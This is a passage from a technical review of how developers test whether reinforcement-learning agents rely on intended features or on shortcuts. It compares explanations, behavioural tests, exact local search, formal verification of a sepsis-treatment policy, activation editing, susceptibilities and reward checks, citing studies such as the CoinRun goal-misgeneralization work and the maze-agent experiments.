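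After allowing for this, they found that the content of the reasoning modestly influenced decisions. The additional reward didn't measurably increase that influence, and neither kind of training clearly improved the decisions. A reviewer who compared the stated reasons with the expected ones would have seen progress that the other tests did not confirm.

### Explanations as leads

An explanation that is too unreliable to certify an agent can still suggest what to test. If a map highlights an irrelevant object, a developer can change that object in the game and see how the agent responds. A false lead would result in one unnecessary test, which is less serious than deploying a faulty agent because an explanation was wrongly reassuring.

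The hint-pixel study supports this use most directly, because maps led many students to name the unintended feature. The Ms. Pac-Man study supports it less strongly. People who saw maps more often wrote that the agents paid attention mainly to the area around Pac-Man, and Huber and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in the written descriptions to this. A developer could test that observation by moving a distant ghost and checking whether the agent's action changes.

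The experiment by Solomon and colleagues suggests that people notice faults more often when they see cases that reveal them. In Pong, a developer would look for such cases only after suspecting that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle. An explanation can prompt that suspicion if it draws attention to the paddle and the viewer doesn't dismiss the paddle as a normal part of the game.

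## How explanations compare with other tests of a learned policy

A developer who suspects that an agent relies on the wrong feature can test this in several ways. Some tests need only the finished agent and an environment that the developer can change. Others need the network's weights, a complete model of the environment, or copies of the agent saved during training. Explanations can help with most of these methods, usually by suggesting what to test.

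### Behavioural tests in new settings

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin is at the far right end of the level, so reaching the coin and going to the end earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested trained agents with the coin elsewhere. The agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still dodged enemies and obstacles, so the new levels had not simply confused them. This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralization.

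In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied attribution to a CoinRun agent. They found parts of the network that responded to coins, enemies and obstacles, and measured how each part contributed to the agent's estimate of future reward. They also edited the network so that it no longer detected some of the hazards. The agent then failed more often because of those hazards, which is good evidence that it had relied on detecting them.

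The evidence about the coin was much weaker. In their levels too, a coin on the screen meant that the end was near, so an agent heading for the end would have just as much reason to expect a reward when a coin appeared. An attribution could correctly show that the coin raised the agent's estimate without showing where the agent would go if the coin moved. A saliency map probably couldn't have exposed this shortcut either, because "keep going right" is not an object that a map can highlight. Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents, so their result doesn't show that the earlier agent ignored coins.

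A behavioural test can also give different answers in different settings. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere and looked at mazes where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner.

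The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of the 5,239 runs kept for analysis. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, were enough to predict whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps between them, which suggests that cheese attracts the agent when it looks close. So the agent uses the cheese's position in some mazes and largely ignores it in others. A developer who tried only a handful of mazes could have concluded either that the agent worked as intended or that it always went to the corner.

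This kind of test needs no access to the network, but someone has to think of moving the coin or the cheese. An explanation can help most with that step, provided it can represent the agent's shortcut.

### Exact search around one decision

When a state consists of a few named features, each with a limited number of values, a program can try all the nearby combinations without anyone having to guess which feature matters. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, do this for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. They first define the distance between two states s and s′:

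$$d(s, s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numerical}} |x_j - x'_j| \; + \sum_{j \in \text{categorical}} \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$$

Here x_j is the value of feature j. Moving an object three squares counts as three steps, and changing a category, such as a passenger's destination, counts as one.

The search starts from the state in question and runs the policy on every state one step away. Where the action stays the same, the search continues outwards from that state. Where the action changes, it records the state and goes no further in that direction. This produces two things:

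- The *robustness region* is the connected set of states around the original in which the policy takes the same action.
- The *minimal counterfactuals* are the nearest states in which it takes a different action.

The search can't miss a nearest counterfactual. Every earlier state on a shortest path to it is closer to the original, so the policy still takes the original action there and the search continues past it. The program also queries the policy itself, not a surrogate that might differ from it.

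In the simplified Pong, suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle are both at height 7 and the agent's paddle is at 4. Each policy always takes its more likely action and moves down in a tie. Policy B follows the opponent's paddle, so its robustness region includes all ten heights of the ball. Its nearest counterfactuals are three steps away and change only the two paddles, for instance by lowering the opponent's from 7 to 4. Policy A's nearest counterfactuals change only the ball and the agent's own paddle. The search would therefore reveal B's shortcut even to a researcher who had not suspected it.

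Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on Taxi, a small grid world in which the agent collects a passenger from one landmark and drives them to another. When a fully trained agent was in the same square as the passenger, it chose to pick the passenger up, and the robustness region contained just three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action. A designer would hope for this result, because the destination doesn't affect whether a pickup is possible.

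The size of a region doesn't measure quality, though, because a small region can mean precision or fragility, and someone who knows the task has to decide which. The same agent had a region of 125 states for a decision to drive south. A half-trained agent in the same position drove the wrong way, and its region contained one state. In MiniGrid, another grid world, Elashkin and Grumberg interpret a region of two states as a sign of a brittle policy.

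The full search is slow when regions are large, so a faster version stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals. This version can leave out the most important feature. For example, the Pong policy that mostly follows the ball but also slightly follows the opponent's paddle moves up when 0.9b + 0.1e is greater than p. From the same starting state, its only minimal counterfactual raises the agent's own paddle from 4 to 7. Moving the ball alone takes four steps to change the action, and moving the opponent's paddle alone never changes it. The list of minimal counterfactuals therefore includes neither the ball, which the policy mainly follows, nor the opponent's paddle, which is the shortcut.

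The search also covers combinations that may never arise in play, and it can't find a feature that isn't on the researcher's list. An attribution could narrow a long list to the features worth searching over, but if the shortcut got a low score, the search would miss it too.

### Formal verification with an input removed

An exact account of one decision doesn't show whether the decision affects the final result. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* measures this effect for a policy that chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The environment is a mathematical model built from about 17,000 patient records. It groups patients' conditions into 716 states, each described by 47 measurements, and gives the probability of moving between states after each of 25 dose combinations.

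Once the policy is fixed, every state has one treatment and known probabilities for what follows. A program can then calculate the exact probability that a patient survives. For the trained policy it was 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in this model. The worst possible policy would give 0.633.

To measure the importance of an input, the program sets the weights on all connections from that input to zero and recalculates survival over every state that the altered policy can reach. Survival fell most after removing the total amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. The same input ranked first in 93.4% of states in the shuffling test described earlier.

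A simplified model that the paper uses to introduce its notation shows how this differs from a deletion test. From the starting state, treatment 0 leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate state with probability 0.7. Treatment 1 leads to the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. From the intermediate state, the patient survives with probability 0.8. The chances of survival are therefore

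$$\text{treatment 0: } 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86 \qquad \text{treatment 1: } 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

If removing an input makes the policy switch from treatment 0 to treatment 1, a deletion test measures only the drop in the policy's support for treatment 0. Verification shows that survival also falls, from 0.86 to 0.32.

At least within the model, verification therefore deals with two of the assumptions behind a deletion test, that a changed action matters and that the test covers the right states. It doesn't solve the problem of replacement values, because setting an input's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect on the network as setting that input to 0. If the network receives the dose in its original units, 0 means that the patient has had no fluid for four hours, which may be false.

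The paper concludes that the policy relies almost entirely on previous doses instead of the patient's changing condition, and may have learned a simple rule such as continuing the last treatment. The evidence suggests heavy reliance on the previous dose, but removing inputs one at a time can't show that the other 46 contribute little as a group, because when one is removed, others may provide the same information.

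The method needs a complete model of the environment and a policy without memory that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The probabilities it computes are exact for that model, not for real patients. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and the paper warns against using the benchmark to guide medical practice. Still, verifying the survival probability alone would not have revealed a problem, since the policy's score was the best possible. The suspicion about previous doses came from combining verification with explanation methods.

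### Editing activations inside the network

A network computes its output through a series of layers, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. Researchers can sometimes find activations that track a feature, but this doesn't show that the network uses them to choose an action. To test that, they can change the activations while keeping the input fixed and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

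Mini and colleagues did this with the maze agent. Its network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They looked at examples and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was, then replaced the activations in those channels with ones recorded from a different maze. The agent's preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Most of the channels' influence on the agent therefore seems to come from the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they also carry some other information.

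Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value could also send the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, though this worked better for some parts than others. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

Even if editing the 11 channels had changed nothing, the agent might still have been using the cheese through those other routes. A positive result can also mislead, because an edit can produce activations that never occur in normal operation. Copying activations from another maze reduces this risk, as a realistic replacement value does in a deletion test, but the combination of activations from the two mazes may still be unusual.

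The experiments also show that an agent can use the intended feature and a shortcut at the same time. Mini and colleagues recorded the agent's activations in a maze with and without the cheese. Subtracting the difference from the agent's activations made it much less likely to head for the cheese. A similar edit, based on mazes with a higher or lower top-right corner, made the agent more likely to go to the corner. Someone who had tested only the cheese channels would have correctly concluded that the agent used the cheese, but could easily have missed that it also tended to head for the corner.

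Editing activations requires full access to the network. Attribution can help to find promising channels, but the edit is what tests whether they matter.

### Susceptibilities

Two agents can behave identically but work differently inside. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) looks for such differences in an agent that controls a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid with one piece of cheese. In the main experiments, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and in a random place in the rest. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, found that these agents usually learn in three phases. They begin by moving up or left at random, then learn to head for the corner, and finally for the cheese wherever it is.

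In the last phase, the agent takes a nearly optimal route from every starting position, so moving the cheese would reveal no shortcut. Elliott and colleagues instead measure how each part of the network responds to a small change in the training conditions. The susceptibility of component C to starting state s₀ is

$$\chi_C(s_0) = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid h)}\big[O_C(w)\big]\Big|_{h=0}$$

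where h is how much more often episodes start in s₀, and p(w | h) is a distribution over the network's possible weights w that favours those with low regret. (Regret is how far the expected return falls short of the best possible.) O_C measures how much regret rises when only the weights in component C vary, and n and β control how strongly the distribution favours low regret. A positive value means, roughly, that more episodes starting in s₀ would require more complexity in that component.

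As the agents entered the last phase, their starting states separated into two groups. In one group, the mouse started below or to the right of the cheese, so heading for the corner had already been a good strategy. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network still handled these states with a simpler routine from the earlier phase.

Activation editing supports part of this account. The researchers took the difference between the activations for a state and for its mirror image, with the cheese on the opposite side of the mouse, and added increasing amounts of it until the agent stopped moving towards the cheese. When they edited the last hidden layer, the directions that susceptibilities had singled out were harder to disrupt in 76% of 79 agents trained with the cheese placed at random from the start.

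Other results fit less well. If the difference were left over from the corner phase, it should have been weaker in agents that skipped that phase, but it was stronger. Susceptibilities can also miss a difference that is still there. Among agents trained with random placement, they singled out one or two directions in 80 of 101 agents early in training but in only 2 of 97 at the end, even though the same directions remained harder to disrupt. A researcher who calculated susceptibilities only for the finished agents would have found almost no sign of the difference.

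Susceptibilities relate starting states to parts of the network, not input features to actions, so they can't confirm or refute a claim that the agent uses a particular feature. They might help a researcher choose which starting states to examine more closely. Each estimate takes a lot of computation because it requires sampling many versions of the network and measuring the regret of each. Elliott and colleagues have so far applied them only to this small grid.

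### Following saliency through training

Researchers can use saved copies of an agent to see when a feature became important. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, averages it over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and repeats the calculation throughout training. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in an object's saliency must come from the network's weights rather than the object's size or brightness, though this doesn't show that the saliency maps are faithful.

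In Breakout, the saliency of agents trained with four algorithms first shifted from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle. Later, the bricks' share rose to about 60% in agents trained with DQN and a variant called QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for PPO and a related algorithm, A2C. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above it had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

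The profile therefore correctly indicated which agents would be vulnerable to this change. But PPO agents are not robust in general. The performance of the PPO agent that Blüml and colleagues tested collapsed when they recoloured the ball and paddle. This is consistent with the profiles, since PPO agents gave most of their saliency to objects other than the bricks.

Another experiment used a simulated arm that presses one of four coloured buttons to match a display. The agents gave more weight to the arm's sense of its own position than to vision. The researchers suspected the agents had memorised where the buttons were. When they trained other agents with buttons that moved, the buttons had significantly higher saliency. This fits the suspicion, but a more direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones and see whether it reached for the old positions.

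The paper says that attention profiles alone can't establish whether a policy uses the features they highlight, so it pairs them with behavioural tests. The profiles add information about when saliency changes during training. If saliency on a suspicious object rises sharply at some point, a developer can test copies of the policy from before and after the rise, and perhaps find out what in the training caused it.

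### Checking a learned reward

When an agent learns its reward function from examples, a developer can check the reward before training a policy on it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for people walking dogs, but never include a dog on its own. Several reward functions fit these data equally well. One rewards stopping for pedestrians or dogs, as the designers intend. Another rewards stopping only when a pedestrian and a dog appear together, and a car trained on it might not stop for a stray dog.

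In a verification test, the developer picks a state from the training data, and the system shows the reward it has learned for that state, with an attribution that scores each feature's contribution. If a tester rejects the attribution, the system offers one from another reward function that fits the data, the tester picks the better of the two, and the system updates the reward. For the car, a tester would see the problem from a low score for "dog" and would not need a recording of a stray dog.

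How much passing the test establishes depends on the form of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, its gradient is the list of weights and is the same in every state, so one approved gradient determines the whole function. A saliency map that shows only absolute values doesn't show the sign of each weight, so as many as 2^d different rewards could produce the same map. If the reward is a neural network, even a signed gradient describes the reward only near the tested state, and the reward could depend on other features elsewhere.

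The missing signs had a large effect in the dog-walking experiment. The best possible policy scored −2.00, and policies based on rewards checked with signed gradients averaged −2.01. Without explanations, the average was −4.19. Checking the reward with absolute-value maps was much worse than not checking it, with an average of −15.6, because the maps showed that dogs were important but not whether the car should stop for them or be rewarded for carrying on.

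Mahmud and colleagues also assume in these experiments that the tester's feedback is accurate, and they describe no human participants. In practice, a tester could approve an attribution just because it looked plausible.

Passing the test is evidence about the reward but not the policy, so a developer still needs to test the policy trained on that reward. The CoinRun agents were correctly rewarded for reaching the coin but still learned to run to the end of the level.

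### Choosing a test

The table compares these tests as ways of checking the claim that an agent relies on a particular feature.

| Test | Access needed | States covered | Can it refute the claim? | Typical false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in a changed environment | the agent and an environment to change | those the agent reaches after the change | yes, if relying on the feature predicts different behaviour | nobody changed the feature that the agent really uses |
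| Exact local search (STACHE) | queries to the policy and a list of discrete features | the connected states around one decision, including impossible ones | yes, for that decision | the search stops before it reaches states where the shortcut matters |
| Verification with an input removed (COOL-MC) | the policy and a complete model of the environment | every state the policy can reach in the model | only for reliance that affects the calculated probability | the shortcut works in the model but not in reality |
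| Editing activations | the network's weights and activations | the inputs tested | only in part, because the network may have another route | the agent uses the intended feature, but also a shortcut |
| Susceptibilities | the weights and the training environment | the chosen starting states | no | the measured difference disappears while the network still treats the states differently |
| Attention trajectories | copies saved during training and labelled objects | a fixed set of inputs | not without a behavioural test | saliency is high on the intended object |
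| Verification of a learned reward | the reward function and a tester who knows what the designers intended | selected training states | for the reward, but not for the policy | the reward is right, but the policy learns a shortcut |

A developer can combine an explanation with a test that tries to prove it wrong. FAX does this automatically for claims about game agents, and the sepsis policy shows how a developer might do it by hand:

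1. *Turn the explanation into a claim with a rival.* The attribution suggests that the policy chooses the next dose of fluid mainly from the previous dose. The rival claim is that it responds mainly to the patient's condition.
2. *Find a change for which the two claims predict different actions.* The developer takes two patients for whom the policy chooses different doses and swaps only their records of previous fluid. If the first claim is right, the chosen doses should usually swap as well. If the rival is right, each patient should usually keep the original dose. A doctor can exclude pairs that would produce an impossible patient.
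3. *Include a control.* The developer also swaps an input that should matter less, choosing pairs that make the altered patients about equally unusual. If this changes the doses just as often, the policy may simply be reacting to unfamiliar combinations.
4. *Repeat the test widely.* The model has only 716 patient states, so the developer can try every suitable pair and look for groups of patients where the claim fails. As in the mazes, the policy may rely on the feature in some states and not in others.
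5. *Measure the consequences.* If the claim survives, the developer can recalculate survival with records of previous fluid that are wrong or out of date.

The suggestion in step 1 doesn't have to come from an attribution. For Pong, it came from a SCoBot's decision tree.

If the doses don't follow the swapped records, the developer can reject the claim about previous fluid. This doesn't establish that the policy responds sensibly to the patient's condition, since it could be relying on some other input, such as age or ventilator settings. The developer would have to test that claim separately, with its own swaps.
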